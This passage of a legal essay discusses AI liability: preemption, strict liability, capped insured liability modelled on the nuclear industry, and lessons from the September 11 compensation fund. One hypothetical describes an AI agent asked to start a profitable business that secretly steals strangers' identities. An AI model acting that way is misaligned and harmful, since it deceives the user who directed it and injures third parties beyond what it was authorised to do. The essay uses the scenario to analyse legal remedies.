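A state's savings clause cannot preserve lawsuits that Congress preempts, and SB 53 itself gives way to any federal law that preempts it. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, objected that the moratorium would replace emerging state rules with no accountability at all. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas had defended it as a way to avoid dozens of inconsistent state laws. Weil replied that strict liability avoids this problem because it makes companies pay for the harm they cause rather than follow different instructions in each state. He was open to a single federal liability rule but doubted that Congress would pass one.

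Both Weil and the civil recourse theorists have reason to want a savings clause in any federal AI statute, but to protect different things. A clause that saved only common-law claims would preserve the negligence suit, which matters most to Goldberg and Zipursky, but might not preserve new state statutes like the one proposed in Rhode Island's SB 358, which Weil helped design. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and it secretly steals strangers' identities. Under the bill, the strangers could recover from the developer by showing that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. They would not have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

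Even a broad clause preserving lawsuits may not protect every claim. Federal car-safety law had one, but in 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a suit claiming that Honda should have fitted an airbag. Regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices, and a verdict for the plaintiff would have conflicted with that policy. A federal AI rule that offered developers a choice of safety methods could also block lawsuits unless Congress said otherwise.

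### The nuclear bargain

The Price-Anderson Act shows what a legislature can offer victims in exchange for limiting their claims. It originally capped total damages from a nuclear accident at $560 million. People who lived near planned reactors in North and South Carolina argued that the cap deprived them of property without due process, since a bad accident could cost far more. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the cap. The Court doubted that the Constitution required Congress to give victims anything in return, but found that the Act gave them enough. They could recover without proving negligence or paying for a long trial, and even without the cap, such an accident would probably have bankrupted the power company.

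The Act did not give the industry immunity from every suit. Karen Silkwood, who worked at a nuclear fuel plant, was contaminated with plutonium, and her father sued the plant's owner, Kerr-McGee, on behalf of her estate. The company argued that federal safety regulation barred punitive damages. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1984. Congress had provided no federal remedy for people in her position, and the Court found it hard to believe that Congress would "without comment, remove all means of judicial recourse". Goldberg sees a concern for redress behind the decision, though the Court presented it as a reading of what Congress intended.

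Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar bargain for AI. It would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer alone would be strictly liable for the damage, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance for that amount. Trout argues that a cap and a single defendant would make the risk insurable by limiting what insurers could lose and how many lawsuits they would have to fight.

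Trout also expects insurers to make developers safer. Nuclear insurers inspect reactors, and the industry's own safety body once helped remove a power company's chief executive by telling the board about warnings he had ignored. AI insurers would probably have to pool their money to cover such large risks, which would give them a shared reason to pay for safety research. Trout does not think insurers could fully replace regulation.

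A civil recourse theorist could accept much of this. The victim would still have a claim against the company whose system hurt her, and insurance would make the claim worth more. Strict liability need not be a problem either. Goldberg suggests that when victims can seldom prove what went wrong inside a factory, a rule that spares them from proving fault may amount to a presumption that the manufacturer did something wrong. The same could be true of strict liability for harm from an AI model that even its developer cannot fully explain.

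She would find it harder to accept a rule that only the developer can be liable. Suppose a hospital ignores the developer's warnings, lets an AI agent control its drug pumps without supervision, and many patients die. Their families could not sue the hospital, which most obviously wronged them, and the developer would have to pay for the hospital's carelessness. Goldberg imagines a state that makes large software companies pay for ordinary car accidents, and says this would be unconstitutional because the companies had not wronged the victims. Trout's rule is much easier to defend because the developer's system would at least have been involved, but it becomes harder to defend as the developer's part in the disaster shrinks.

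Whether the cap helps victims depends on how much the developer could have paid without it. Trout would set it well above that amount, and suggests that raising it far beyond $200 billion would make developers do less rather than take more care. If an accident does $1 trillion of damage and the developer is worth $50 billion, ordinary law would get victims at most five cents for each dollar they lost, while an insured cap of $200 billion would get them 20 cents. If the developer is worth $500 billion, the same cap cuts their recovery from 50 cents to 20. A fixed cap that helps victims when a legislature adopts it could therefore end up protecting developers at victims' expense as developers grow. A civil recourse theorist would also want an exception for developers that had been reckless, like the one workers' compensation makes for deliberate injuries.

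### What the September 11 families gave up

Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed a law that limited the airlines' liability and created a fund to pay the injured and the families of the dead without proof of fault. Sebok (2004) explains in *The Special Master's Report on the September 11th Victims Compensation Fund* that people who took the money gave up the right to sue. The fund paid about $7 billion, including an average of around $2 million for each death. About 97% of eligible families took part, and only about 100 people filed lawsuits. The fund would be close to an ideal replacement for tort law if victims wanted only compensation.

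In *Framing the Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse* (2008), Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Southern California, studied how people chose between the fund and a lawsuit. She surveyed or spoke to more than 150 people who had been injured or had lost a relative. *Choosing Cash or the Courthouse* (Craig 2008) reports that those who chose the fund most often wanted to avoid the distress of a lawsuit, and that many also wanted quicker payment or closure. Yet more than half of them called the decision difficult, and nearly half of all claims to the fund arrived in the last month of the two years allowed. One respondent said, "We got money because they didn't want us to sue."

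They felt that they were giving up three things besides money: information about what happened, a public judgment about who was responsible, and a part in ensuring that others learned from it. Only a quarter thought that the terrorists bore more than half of the responsibility, and many also blamed airport security firms and the intelligence agencies. *Choice Between Cash and the Courthouse* (Silsby, 2008) reports Hadfield's remark that a lawsuit is the only way a housewife from New Jersey can make the president of American Airlines answer questions about her husband's death. She said the official investigation was no substitute because it left out matters such as poorly enforced fire codes.

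Hadfield's sample may overrepresent people with strong views, because she reached some of them through other participants. Only ten of her respondents had sued, too few for statistical analysis. A separate survey of 71 claimants, *Perceptions of Procedural and Distributive Justice*, found that they were reasonably satisfied with how the fund treated them and less satisfied with how it divided the money. That finding is compatible with Hadfield's, since someone can be treated courteously and still wish she had learned more.

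Some lawyers doubt that a lawsuit would have given the families what they wanted. Replying to *When families lose a loved one* (2008), a mediator's blog post about the study, the litigator Michael Webster wrote, "There is only one outcome you get from the Courts: money." He is right that plaintiffs who win at trial normally get a payment, not an explanation. But before trial, a plaintiff can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which a fund does not allow. Settlement often ends this process early. By March 2008, all but six of the September 11 suits had settled.

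Hadfield's findings only partly support civil recourse theory. They show that people value the power to call a wrongdoer to account, even when an alternative pays equally well. But many of these people wanted to use that power to protect strangers from the next disaster, which is closer to what Weil wants from tort law. Goldberg can accept this, because his theory lets victims decide whether to sue and for what reasons.

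Hadfield recommended paying victims without making them give up the right to sue, or creating a forum with simplified versions of a lawsuit's main powers. Either idea could work for AI. A fund for families like the Raines could pay them promptly and still let them question the engineers who designed the chatbot's safeguards.

### Trading redress for prevention

All this assumes that victims survive to ask questions and companies survive to answer them. A catastrophe might leave neither, or leave survivors with nearly worthless claims. Suppose again that a developer worth $500 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk of a $5 trillion disaster, in which a shopkeeper would lose $100,000. She could recover at most $10,000, because the developer could cover only a tenth of the total losses. Her expected loss is therefore one thousandth of the remaining $90,000, or $90. If a legislature abolished her claim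 but halved the chance of the disaster, her expected loss would fall to $50, and she would be less likely to die. It is hard to see why respect for her would require rejecting that trade.

Goldberg's theory does not clearly forbid immunity. He defers more to a legislature that limits claims to protect the same people from the same injury, and *Duke Power* upheld a liability cap partly because victims would have had little to collect without it. But this argument supports immunity only for disasters too large for the developer to pay for, and a legislature could easily set the threshold much lower. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That threshold is sensible for requiring a safety plan but too low for immunity, since at $10 million a life, a developer worth $500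 billion could compensate the families of 51 people with about a thousandth of its wealth.

The September 11 families wanted things besides money, and those things would still matter if the company responsible for an AI disaster went bankrupt. Survivors could still want to know who had ignored a warning, and a public inquiry with the power to question witnesses could tell them even if there was no money left. A legislature that took away their legal claims would have good reason to promise such an inquiry in advance.

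Prevention may not require victims to give up their claims. A developer would have no reason to accept stricter rules in return for immunity that applied only when victims could collect nothing, because that immunity would save it nothing. In the shopkeeper's case, immunity is worth up to $500 million to the developer, which is also what victims as a group could expect to collect. Immunity might persuade the developer to join a voluntary scheme like Ball's, or not to move abroad. But a legislature that can order the precaution does not need the developer's consent, so it could lower the shopkeeper's risk and let her keep her claim.
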